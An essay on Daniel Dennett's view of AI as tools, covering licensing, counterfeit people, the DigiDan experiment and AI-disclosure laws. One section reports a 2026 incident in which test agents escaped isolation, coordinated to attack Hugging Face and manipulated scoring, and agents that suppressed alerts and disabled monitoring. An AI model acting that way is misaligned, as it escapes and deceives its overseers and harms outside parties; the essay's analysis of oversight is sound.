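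Choosing is fairly safe in that case, because a laboratory can test whether a material has the property. A doctor often has no such test and has to weigh her own opinion against the machine's. Suppose only two diagnoses are possible, the machine correctly diagnoses 90 of every 100 patients, the doctor correctly diagnoses 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 patients, and the machine will be right on 18 of those.

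| What the doctor does when they disagree | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always trusts herself | 80 |
| Always trusts the machine | 90 |
| Always knows which of them to trust | 98 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Keeping a person in charge does harm if she trusts herself too much, and does nothing if she approves whatever the machine proposes. It helps only if she knows where the machine tends to go wrong, so Dennett's division of labour needs people who know this. Most of his practical proposals were about how to produce such people.

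### Licences, bonds and a test for the judge

In 2017 Dennett and Enoch Lambert suggested treating AI systems as co-pilots, which help but never take responsibility for the result. They wanted users to be strictly liable for any harm from decisions they made with an AI system's help, even if they had been careful. Their reason was that these systems "do not have skin in the game". They added that simulated interests would not be enough, though they didn't rule out that an AI system could one day have genuine ones.

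They also proposed a kind of apprenticeship. A system that can talk would first have to teach its user, and would give no other help until she had shown some expertise. She would have to understand the limits of its help and what remained her responsibility, but would not have to master all the system's knowledge.

By 2019 Dennett was arguing that we should license the operators of powerful AI systems, as we license pharmacists and crane operators, and also make them post a bond. A company that issues a bond promises to pay if the operator does damage, so it has to work out how likely that is. Dennett hoped that bonding companies and insurers would press the makers of AI systems to go to "extraordinary lengths" to find and disclose weaknesses. The resulting lists of questions that a system can't responsibly answer would be far longer than the lists of side effects in television drug advertisements.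 Makers who "overlooked" a flaw would face heavy penalties.

To get a licence, an operator would take a reversed Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human. Dennett admired Turing but thought the test had encouraged engineers to make machines that deceive people. His version tests the judge, who gets a licence only once she can spot the system's gaps and the answers that go beyond its competence. For example, a hospital pharmacist might spend a week with a program that recommends doses. She would pass if she noticed that it mixes up two drugs with similar names, and that it gives confident answers about newborn babies although it has hardly any data on them.

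Dennett made this test the subject of a public lecture in June 2019. The abstract in LCFI's *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2019* (2019) describes the aim as maintaining "bright lines between tools, tool-makers, and tool-users". He acknowledged that the training would develop "an ugly talent, reeking of racism or species-ism", because operators would have to resist treating an apparent person as a person. He expected even the best operators to occasionally give in and befriend their tools.

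A more practical difficulty is that companies replace their AI models every few months and the new one may have different faults, whereas a pharmacist's knowledge of aspirin will still apply next year. Aviation has a partial solution, because airline pilots must qualify separately for each type of aircraft they fly. The scheme also can't cover everyone who asks a chatbot for advice. Dennett introduced it when discussing life-or-death decisions, where it makes most sense. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a weak version for high-risk systems. It calls for the people who oversee these systems to understand their limitations and be aware of the tendency to trust them too much, but it doesn't require them to find any faults to qualify.

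The earlier plan made users strictly liable for mistakes, although a doctor or driver can see very little of how the system works. The 2019 plan also corrects this weakness by penalizing makers, which puts some of the cost on the people best placed to find the fault.

### The pull towards autonomy

Chalmers called Dennett's picture a beautiful vision but doubted that it was realistic. He pointed out that navigation software at first only showed you a route, but then Tesla added a button that let the car follow the route by itself, changing lanes and freeways. He expected the same to happen wherever speed makes money or wins battles. An army might begin with an AI system that advises a soldier on targets, but it would soon take the soldier out of the loop if its enemy's weapons could act without one.

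Dennett didn't dispute the incentives to build autonomous AI. He answered that if market pressures and cleverness made it inevitable, "we're in for a very bad future indeed". That answer describes the danger but not how to avoid it. His comparison with the Atlantic bridge doesn't help either, because whoever built the bridge would lose a fortune, while someone who builds an autonomous agent can make one and leave other people to bear much of the risk.

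The writer Gwern Branwen made a stronger version of this objection in a 2016 essay. He argued that agents are better than tools at thinking as well as acting, because an agent can choose which experiment to run or which page to read next. If he is right, a company that limits its AI system to giving advice will get worse advice.

The best reply is that incentives depend partly on the law. Bonds and penalties of the kind Dennett proposed could make removing a human check cost a firm more than it saves. They work less well when the damage is hard to trace or too large for the firm to pay for, and they hardly work at all between armies. Chalmers recalled asking people at West Point whether they thought superintelligence should be prevented. They said no, and added that an American superintelligence would be better than a Chinese one.

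Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has since proposed a more technical way to keep AI systems from being agents. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate how probable each one is. Another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. For example, it might take into account several theories of how a drug works and put the chance of liver damage at 4%.

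The Scientist AI is close to the oracle Dennett wanted, but Bengio would also give it a job that Dennett kept for people. It could serve as a guardrail for AI systems that act. Before an agent did anything, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the probability was too high. This partly answers Chalmers's objection, since the check runs at machine speed. But a human no longer makes the choice, and the Scientist AI has to be better at foreseeing harm than the agent is at disguising it.

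Turning an oracle into an agent isn't hard either. You ask it which action would make the most money, have another program carry out the answer, tell it what happened and ask again. So whether an AI system remains a tool depends on what people connect it to as well as how engineers build it, and Dennett was right to think that keeping AI systems as tools would take political and legal work.

An obedient tool with no conscience also has the drawback that it will help whoever holds it, unless its makers have built in a refusal. A human colleague might refuse to help a government track down its critics. Dennett wanted his oracles to have "no conscience", though he came close to stating this drawback himself when he quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that people might use machines to increase their control over everyone else.

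### Could a tool be a wronged servant?

In 2015 Dennett called the AI of the day "a mindless slave". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had already defended a similar view in a 2010 chapter, "Robots Should Be Slaves". She argued that because we design and own robots and decide what they will be like, we should not make any to which we would owe something. She was not arguing that we may own artificial people. She has since said she regrets the title, because the word "slave" can't be separated from its human history.

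Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, consider this history central. They argue that building a human-like worker means building a slave, since it would have a psychology like ours and could suffer and fear death. They accuse Bryson of assuming that AI systems will not be conscious. That isn't quite fair, because her advice is about what we should build. But her advice, like Dennett's, offers little guidance to someone who has built a conscious system by accident.

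Dennett's account of consciousness makes such an accident easier to imagine. During the debate he said that human consciousness is distinctive because we can examine our own internal states, and keep doing so indefinitely. Engineers have commercial reasons to build something like this, because a system that can examine its own reasoning makes fewer mistakes. They could gradually succeed without ever deciding to create a conscious agent, and the company's lawyers might still call the system a tool.

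Philosophers disagree about whether it would be acceptable to build a servant that enjoys its work. Steve Petersen has argued that it could be permissible to build robots that want to do our laundry. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza replied that it would be wrong to design a being with the moral standing of a person and make it too servile to appreciate its own worth. Dennett's policy has the advantage that nobody has to settle this dispute if engineers succeed in making only things without feelings.

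Dietrich et al. draw the opposite lesson and want AI systems to work with us as colleagues rather than for us. They agree with Dennett that it is pointless to copy human intelligence, because "humans are not in short supply". They want systems whose strengths make up for our weaknesses. A good one would recognize when it couldn't solve a problem alone, and would understand people and other machines well enough to ask the right one for help.

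Some of this is compatible with Dennett's view. He wanted operators to have programs that admit when they are stuck, and such a program needn't be able to take responsibility for anything. But Dietrich and colleagues say that a colleague needs a psychology, including a motive to be a team player. They also argued against human-like workers on the grounds that something with a sufficiently rich psychology can suffer. They would therefore have to show that a team player could have enough psychology to be a colleague but not enough to be wronged.

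Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, took Dennett's side in an August 2025 essay. He thought there was no evidence that any existing AI system was conscious, but warned that companies would soon be able to make one that seemed to be. It would combine fluent speech and a long memory with a personality, goals and claims about its own experiences. He expected that people would then campaign for its rights. Suleyman wrote that we should build AI for people rather than to be a person. He wanted companies to stop encouraging the idea that their systems are conscious, and to design them to regularly break the illusion.

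Dennett had made the same prediction in 2019, when he said it would be easy to convince people that robots are conscious and have moral rights, and hard to convince them otherwise. But Suleyman's remedy has a drawback that matters if the servant objection has any force. Chalmers said that talking to a machine about its experiences would do the most to persuade him that it was conscious. If a company has trained its system to deny having any experiences, we learn nothing from the denial. If we knew which features make a system conscious, it would be safer to avoid building them than to hide the signs of consciousness.

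### An attack that no human directed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of some experimental models, with its usual safeguards reduced. The AI agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another, but they got out and, over about two and a half days, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), the research organisation METR estimated that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that some 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were collaborating to manipulate the test's scoring, but warned that its analysis was limited because the logs were enormous and incomplete.

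The agents were not colleagues in Dennett's sense, since nobody has suggested that they could answer for what they did. But they don't fit his 2019 description of AI systems as "not agents at all" either. Conscious Entities found that claim odd at the time, because the earlier Dennett would have treated agency as a matter of degree and of how best to explain a thing's behaviour. What happened in July is hard to explain without saying that the agents were trying to get a better score.

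During the 2019 debate, the computer scientist Stuart Russell sent in a question asking whether there was no middle ground between conscious entities and tools, such as a program that pursues goals in the real world with great competence but isn't conscious. Dennett agreed that there could be very intelligent systems without consciousness and explained what they would lack, but he didn't say whether they would be tools.

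For Dennett, calling something a tool implied both that people answer for what it does and that they can control it. In July, only the first was true. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the attack as a warning that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", but OpenAI still had to answer for it.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of rogue AI systems as science fiction. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. An OpenAI spokesman objected in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging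 Face hack* that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The company and the state can both be right about the facts. A dog's owner has to pay when it bites the postman, even though nobody told it to. California's case, which no court has ruled on yet, follows Dennett's advice not to shift responsibility to the machine. It doesn't depend on whether the agents had intentions, feelings or anything to lose.

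Whether the lawsuit will make OpenAI more careful depends on the remedy. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations and fined both OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice. The court might count violations differently, though. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged misconduct and for orders that would change how the company works, which could matter much more.

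Dennett's other remedies work less well here. Licensing assumes that the operator and the maker check each other, since the operator's insurer wants to know about flaws that the maker might prefer to hide, but OpenAI was both operator and maker. A reversed Turing test might have shown whether its staff knew their models' weaknesses, but the state says they did know, and that the problem was how they contained and monitored the models. Looking for a system's dangerous abilities is also dangerous in a way that testing a pharmacist on a program that recommends doses is not.

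Requiring people to choose among a machine's proposals would have prevented the attack if the requirement could have been enforced. But if each of the 700 agents took just one action a minute, they would take about 2.5 million actions in two and a half days, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 7,000 hours. People could instead approve only the most important actions, such as any connection to the outside world, but the agents in July got past a barrier that was supposed to prevent such connections.

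Dennett's motto also assumes that a tool can get smarter and stay under control. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta points out that OpenAI discovered agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable the monitoring meant to catch them, and that about a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If the research is right, each improvement makes a tool harder to keep under control, even if nobody intends to build a colleague.

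## Counterfeit people: the 2023 call for a ban

A tool that stays under its owner's control can still do harm if the people it talks to think it is a person. Dennett (2023) warned of this danger in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay published in *The Atlantic* that May. He called AI systems that pass for human beings "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted governments to outlaw both making them and passing them on, with extremely severe penalties for either offence.

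The essay runs to only about 1,200 words, and it packs in a lot. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Counterfeit money undermines the trust that society depends on, so states have always treated counterfeiting as a very serious crime.
2. AI now lets anybody make counterfeit people who can pass for real in many digital settings.
3. We are poorly defended, because we naturally take the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly, and even experts find this almost impossible to resist.
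4. Once counterfeits are common, we stop trusting real people as well.
5. Powerful people, companies and governments can use counterfeits to hold our attention and talk us into policies that leave us still easier to manipulate. Or we may simply stop paying attention.
6. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, which can't survive this.

To illustrate the fourth step, Dennett asked how you would respond if friends and family probed you with trick questions every time you tried to talk to them online. Much of this burden would fall on honest people. For example, a daughter who lost her phone and messaged her parents from a stranger's would have to prove who she was before they sent her the train fare.

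Dennett's contract argument, which the essay doesn't mention, helps explain why he found fake people so alarming. We trust strangers partly because they could lose their money, reputation or freedom. A counterfeit person gets the same trust without risking any of these. If a landlord you have met only online promises to return your deposit, you are relying on there being somebody you could sue.

Dennett used even stronger language in conversation. He told the journalist Tom Chatfield that releasing such systems en masse was "social vandalism", according to *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2026), a blog post that borrows the essay's title and quotes Chatfield. Chatfield explains that convincing fakes endanger people's ability to judge together what others claim, experience and do.

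Dennett also warned that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. If people spend the most time with the chatbots that flatter them best, and companies model the next version on those, flattery will spread even if nobody plans it and no chatbot copies itself onto another computer. But companies choose what to copy, so this kind of evolution is easier to interrupt than the pandemic Dennett compared it to.

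### Marks and penalties

Dennett based his practical proposal on a safeguard against counterfeit banknotes. Most of the world's currencies carry a pattern of small rings called the EURion constellation, and many scanners and photocopiers block copying when they detect it. Dennett wanted AI companies to put a similar, almost indelible mark in whatever their systems produce. Phones, computers and televisions would detect the mark and interrupt with a warning. He admitted that this would not be foolproof, but he hoped it would make counterfeit people no more of a nuisance than counterfeit money is for most of us.

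The comparison fails in an important respect because Dennett's mark would go on the fakes, whereas central banks print the rings on genuine notes. Leaving out his mark would therefore improve a forgery rather than spoil it. His scheme needs the cooperation of everyone who makes a good enough model, including those who publish models that anybody can download and alter. Marking real people instead would avoid this problem, but everyone would then have to prove that they were human before speaking online.

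Conversation is also hard to mark. In one well-known method for text, a secret rule splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model chooses more often from the favoured half. A human writer doesn't know the rule, so about half of her words will be favoured ones. If 140 words out of 200 are favoured, it is almost certainly not a coincidence. A 20-word message with 14 favoured words has the same proportion, but chance would produce at least that many about 6% of the time. A fake person who sends short messages would therefore be hard to expose until the conversation had gone on for a while.

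Dennett's proposal relied on penalties to make people cooperate. He opposed capital punishment but thought it would be reassuring if executives and their technicians risked life in prison as well as billions in restitution. He wanted companies to be liable for any misuse of their products and of "the products of their products". He also called for strict liability, which he and Lambert had earlier proposed for the users of AI systems.

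The penalties would fall on people who have something to lose. In Dennett's view, no threat can deter a chatbot, but its maker can go bankrupt and the maker's chief executive can go to jail. Large penalties also make some sense arithmetically. If a company stands to gain $100 million from an unmarked chatbot and has a 1 in 50 chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $5 billion to outweigh the gain on average. Few companies could pay that, which is a reason to threaten executives with something other than a fine.

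But strict liability is a poor basis for prison, and the essay doesn't separate the two. If thieves stole a model from a careful company, stripped out its marks and used it to defraud pensioners, making the company compensate the pensioners could be reasonable. Jailing an engineer who had done everything she could to prevent the theft would conflict with Dennett's own view that people deserve punishment when they could have controlled what they did and have no excuse.

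### A machine that answered for Dennett

Dennett had already encountered a language model that imitated him. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, working with Matthew Crosby and David Schwitzgebel, built it in the early 2020s and called it DigiDan. They took GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and trained it further on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles.

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* reports the main test, which was a multiple-choice quiz. The team put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and then to DigiDan, and collected four answers from the machine to each question without picking out the best. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes how 425 people then tried to spot Dennett's answer among the five. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* gives the scores for each group:

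| Who took the quiz | How many | Average score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited through an online research platform | 98 | 1.2 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 4.8 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 5.1 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |

The researchers had expected the experts to get 80% right. None of them got all ten, and only one got nine.

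The experts' score makes DigiDan sound more convincing than it was, because each question offered four machine answers alongside Dennett's. An expert who is four times as likely to pick Dennett's answer as any particular machine answer will be right only half the time. With only one machine answer, the same expert would be right 80% of the time. Participants also couldn't ask follow-up questions. Schwitzgebel told Vice that the quiz was not a Turing test, and that a proper one would involve a long discussion with someone who knew how chatbots work.

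Dennett thought that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good", though a few were nonsense or got his views plainly wrong. He said he would readily endorse a few of the best. He also called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and said that legislation should outlaw some uses of such systems. He made these comments in July 2022, ten months before his essay and several months before ChatGPT came out.

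The question that fooled the experts most was whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs. Eleven of the 25 chose a DigiDan answer that some existing robots already had beliefs. Only five chose Dennett's own answer. He had written that smart machines thankfully have no beliefs, because they are not autonomous agents and can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby".

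In *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), Schwitzgebel defends the experts. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett was famous for attributing beliefs to chess computers, and far more of his writing comes from those decades than from his late period of scepticism about AI. The machine's answer to this question was arguably closer to Dennett's books than his own answer was. Schwitzgebel suggests that by 2023 Dennett may have thought that real belief requires a creature to test its ideas, for instance by trying out a plan in its head before acting on it.

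An earlier trial exposed an inconsistency in the model's answers that the quiz could not. In *How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?*, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) asked a version of the model what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, meaning an inner feel to its experience. Two of its four answers were more or less yes and two were more or less no. A philosopher who gave both answers in one afternoon would have to explain herself, but the model had nothing to explain or take back because it had never taken a position.

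DigiDan also shows that Dennett's ban needs a narrower definition. Dennett gave the team his files and agreed to the experiment, and they promised not to publish any of the machine's text without his consent. A ban on creating counterfeit people, read literally, might cover this too. Karpus and Strasser argue that in some circumstances a person should regard a digital replica as a genuine extension of herself. They start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions, is what matters in survival. The natural way to exempt such a replica is to ban passing it off as the living person, but not making it.

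### Is impersonation the main harm?

Much of what Dennett feared could happen without machines that seem human. A video app can hold a teenager's attention for five hours a day without pretending to be a person. A government can flood the internet with false statistics that have no apparent author. The essay's paragraph about controlling our attention would apply to either.

Labels may not make AI-written messages less persuasive, either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the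 messages changed people's minds.

Disclosure can still be useful despite that result. A good argument about college sports is equally good whoever wrote it, but a message that begins "Grandma, I've had an accident" is persuasive only because of who seems to be sending it. Dennett's proposal is much better suited to this kind of impersonation than to AI-written arguments passed off as human, although his worry about democracy is mostly about those arguments.

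In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023), a philosopher who had commented on a draft of Dennett's essay, questions its claims about money and democracy. He agrees that companies are designing systems to make us treat them as persons, and thinks that Dennett, of all people, deserves a hearing on this. But he doubts that rulers made counterfeiting a capital crime because it harmed society. He argues that it mainly threatened their power over the currency, and that in some periods false coins helped trade when gold or silver was scarce. He also points out that the death penalty for counterfeiting disappeared after parliaments took over from kings.

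Schliesser argues that real democracies have never had a fully informed public and rely on parties, newspapers, interest groups and officials to make up for what voters don't know. One of his readers answered that democracy still needs some minimum of informed consent. This seems right, and it gives Dennett a weaker premise that is enough for his argument. He needs to claim only that counterfeit people could corrupt the parties and newspapers too, for example by filling a politician's inbox with messages from thousands of invented constituents.

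Schliesser's main worry is that fear of deception could make us overreact. Passwords and identity checks already protect many transactions, and some still happen face to face. Another of his readers pointed out that a counterfeit person can't turn up for a date or a school board meeting, and a third replied that many boards had moved online during the pandemic. If we respond to counterfeit people by checking everyone's identity everywhere, we might build a surveillance society. Dennett's plan avoids this as long as the marks go on machines, but the pressure to check humans will grow the more often people evade the marks.

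A more suspicious objection is that the ban protects the interests of the people calling for it. Some early studies found that generative AI helps less skilled workers more than skilled ones, so it may erode educated people's advantage. On this view, professors who call for a ban resemble kings who hanged forgers to protect their revenue from the mint. But Dennett's ban would not stop anyone from using AI to write a better letter or learn accounting. An AI tutor helps a weak student just as much when it is clearly identified as a machine. Even if the critic is right about Dennett's motives, counterfeit people could still be dangerous.

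The proposed punishments also drew ridicule. In Splice Today's *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* (2024), a columnist who had attacked Dennett over the essay the year before applied Dennett's label for counterfeit people to himself. Novelists also invent people, but a sensible law would leave them alone because their readers know that the characters are invented. This again suggests that the offence should be deception rather than creation.

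### When is an imitation a counterfeit?

Many readers thought Dennett had no right to call a convincing imitation counterfeit, because he had spent decades arguing against the idea of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are exactly like us in body and behaviour but have no consciousness. Some philosophers argue that because zombies are possible, consciousness must be something more than what a brain does.

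In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) replied that people who claim to imagine a zombie haven't imagined it in enough detail. He compared the idea to removing someone's health while leaving every function and power of her body intact. There would be nothing left to remove, and he thought the same was true of consciousness.

*The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* uses this against Dennett. Its author gave both texts to Claude 2, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, which produced a fairly good objection. The objection is that if an artificial agent matches a human's conversation, emotions, creativity and relationships, no substantive difference remains. Calling the agent fake because of its origin would remove some "ineffable essence" while keeping the behaviour, as believers in zombies do.

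This objection works only if the AI system matches a person perfectly, as a zombie does by definition. DigiDan matched Dennett for only about a paragraph, and the chatbots of 2023 matched people only for the length of a chat. Such differences matter under Dennett's fine-grained functionalism, so he could consistently say that these systems lacked something.

The philosopher David Wallace made a similar point in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*. For Dennett, being an intentional system is a matter of degree, with humans thoroughly intentional and thermostats hardly at all. Wallace thought ChatGPT was slightly intentional, because treating it as a rational agent helped only briefly. He added that the intentional stance could be equally useful for two systems even if only one was conscious, since for Dennett consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact. The two systems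 could not behave alike in every possible situation, though.

Being a person requires more than being an intentional system. Schliesser quotes Dennett's 1971 remark that whatever is true of intentional systems is true of persons, and notes that the reverse doesn't follow. In "Conditions of Personhood" (1976), Dennett also required that persons be able to treat others as persons in return, to communicate in language and to be conscious of themselves in a special way. *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* presents a similar conclusion, reached after an email exchange with Dennett, and interprets him as allowing for conscious beings that are not persons. A dog is conscious, for example, but people would still have grounds for complaint if it passed for a person online.

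So Dennett did not contradict himself, though it is less clear how long his answer will hold. In 2023 he could say that the systems imitated only conversation. AI agents now also write software, buy things, keep notes from one day to the next and change their plans when something goes wrong. His quiz answer denied that machines had beliefs because they couldn't act on them. By that standard, some of these agents would seem to have beliefs.

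His earlier defence of the Turing test adds to the difficulty. In "Can Machines Think?" (1985), he argued that an unrestricted conversation was a demanding test, because nothing could pass it without being able to do countless other clever things. In 2023 he predicted that it would soon be next to impossible to tell counterfeit people from real ones. If he meant in any conversation, however long and probing, then by his earlier argument counterfeit people would be thinkers. He could reply that he meant ordinary online exchanges, which are short and rarely probing, or concede that enormous amounts of training text let a machine pass without the other abilities. The first reply fits the 2023 essay well, since the essay is about what fools people in daily life.

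A functionalist who still claims that today's agents lack the organisation of a person has to say what is missing. Dennett's other work offers some candidates. A person stands by her commitments from one conversation to the next, guards her judgement against manipulation, and has something to lose. Current agents meet these conditions poorly or not at all. But engineers might supply each of them, and "counterfeit" would become less accurate with each one they supplied.

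In a comment on Schliesser's post, Tim Worstall distinguished two kinds of counterfeit coin. Some forgers used cheap metal. Others used the right amount of gold, so their coins were counterfeit only because they were struck outside the king's mint. Dennett could call an AI system counterfeit in the first sense, for lacking what makes someone a person. But his functionalism gives origin no such importance, so he could not object to a system that had everything a person has but came from a laboratory.

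The case for making AI systems identify themselves doesn't depend on whether they are conscious or count as people. A swindler on a dating site is a conscious person, and he still does wrong when he pretends to be a surgeon. An AI system with a mind of its own would do the same wrong if it claimed to be human. The zombie objection is therefore a bigger problem for Dennett's term "counterfeit people" than for his policy on disclosure. But if an AI system really were a person, Dennett would need his other reasons to justify a ban on making it, such as the danger and what we would owe it.

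### What the law now requires

Lawmakers have taken up Dennett's ideas about disclosure and marking, but not his proposed ban on creating counterfeit people. Three sets of rules come especially close to what he wanted.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Makers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as AI-generated in a way that machines can detect. An amendment gave makers of systems already on the market a few more months to add the marks. Anyone who uses a system to make a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter duties for works that are evidently fiction or satire.

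California has several narrower laws. Since 2019 it has banned bots that hide their artificial identity to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way. Since January 2026 the operator of a companion chatbot, one that can keep up a relationship with its user, has had to say clearly that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. Another law requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, but it doesn't cover text, which is how most counterfeit people communicate.

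China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. They require labels that people can see or hear, along with hidden ones in a file's metadata. Online platforms have to look for the hidden labels and warn users when they find one. If a platform finds no label but detects signs of AI, it has to mark the content as suspected AI-generated.

| What Dennett asked for | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
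| A ban on making counterfeit people | No | No | No |
| Disclosure in conversation | Yes, unless it is obvious | For companion chatbots that could mislead, and for deceptive bots in sales and elections | Yes, for systems that simulate human conversation |
| Hidden marks | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Yes, in the file's data |
| Automatic warnings to the public | Not in Article 50 | Large platforms must show a file's origin from 2027 | Platforms must check and warn |
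| A ban on removing marks | Not in Article 50 | Platforms may not knowingly strip them | Nobody may maliciously remove them or supply tools for doing so |
| Severe penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 a day for each marking violation; at least $1,000 to a user harmed by a chatbot violation | Left to other laws |

China comes closest to the ban Dennett proposed on passing along counterfeit people, because its rules cover people who remove labels and platforms that spread the resulting content. However, a provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider then only has to keep a record for six months.

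California comes closest to making companies answer for "the products of their products". A provider that licenses its model to another business must require that business to keep the marking feature, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the business has disabled it. This works for customers with a contract, but it can't recall a model that somebody has already downloaded.

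None of these rules carries a life sentence for executives. A €15 million fine could ruin a small company, but the largest companies could survive even a fine of 3% of turnover. The penalties also fall on companies, whereas Dennett wanted individual executives and engineers to face them.

One rule in the companion chatbot law doesn't fit Dennett's account of the harm, which assumes that the trouble starts when a machine fools somebody. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The legislators evidently thought that a teenager might need reminding even if she has known from the start that she is talking to a machine.

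California will also require a way to mark genuine material. Makers of phones and cameras produced for sale there from 2028 will have to give owners the option of embedding a hidden mark in their photographs and recordings to show that they came from a real device. Of all these rules, this one works most like the rings on a banknote.
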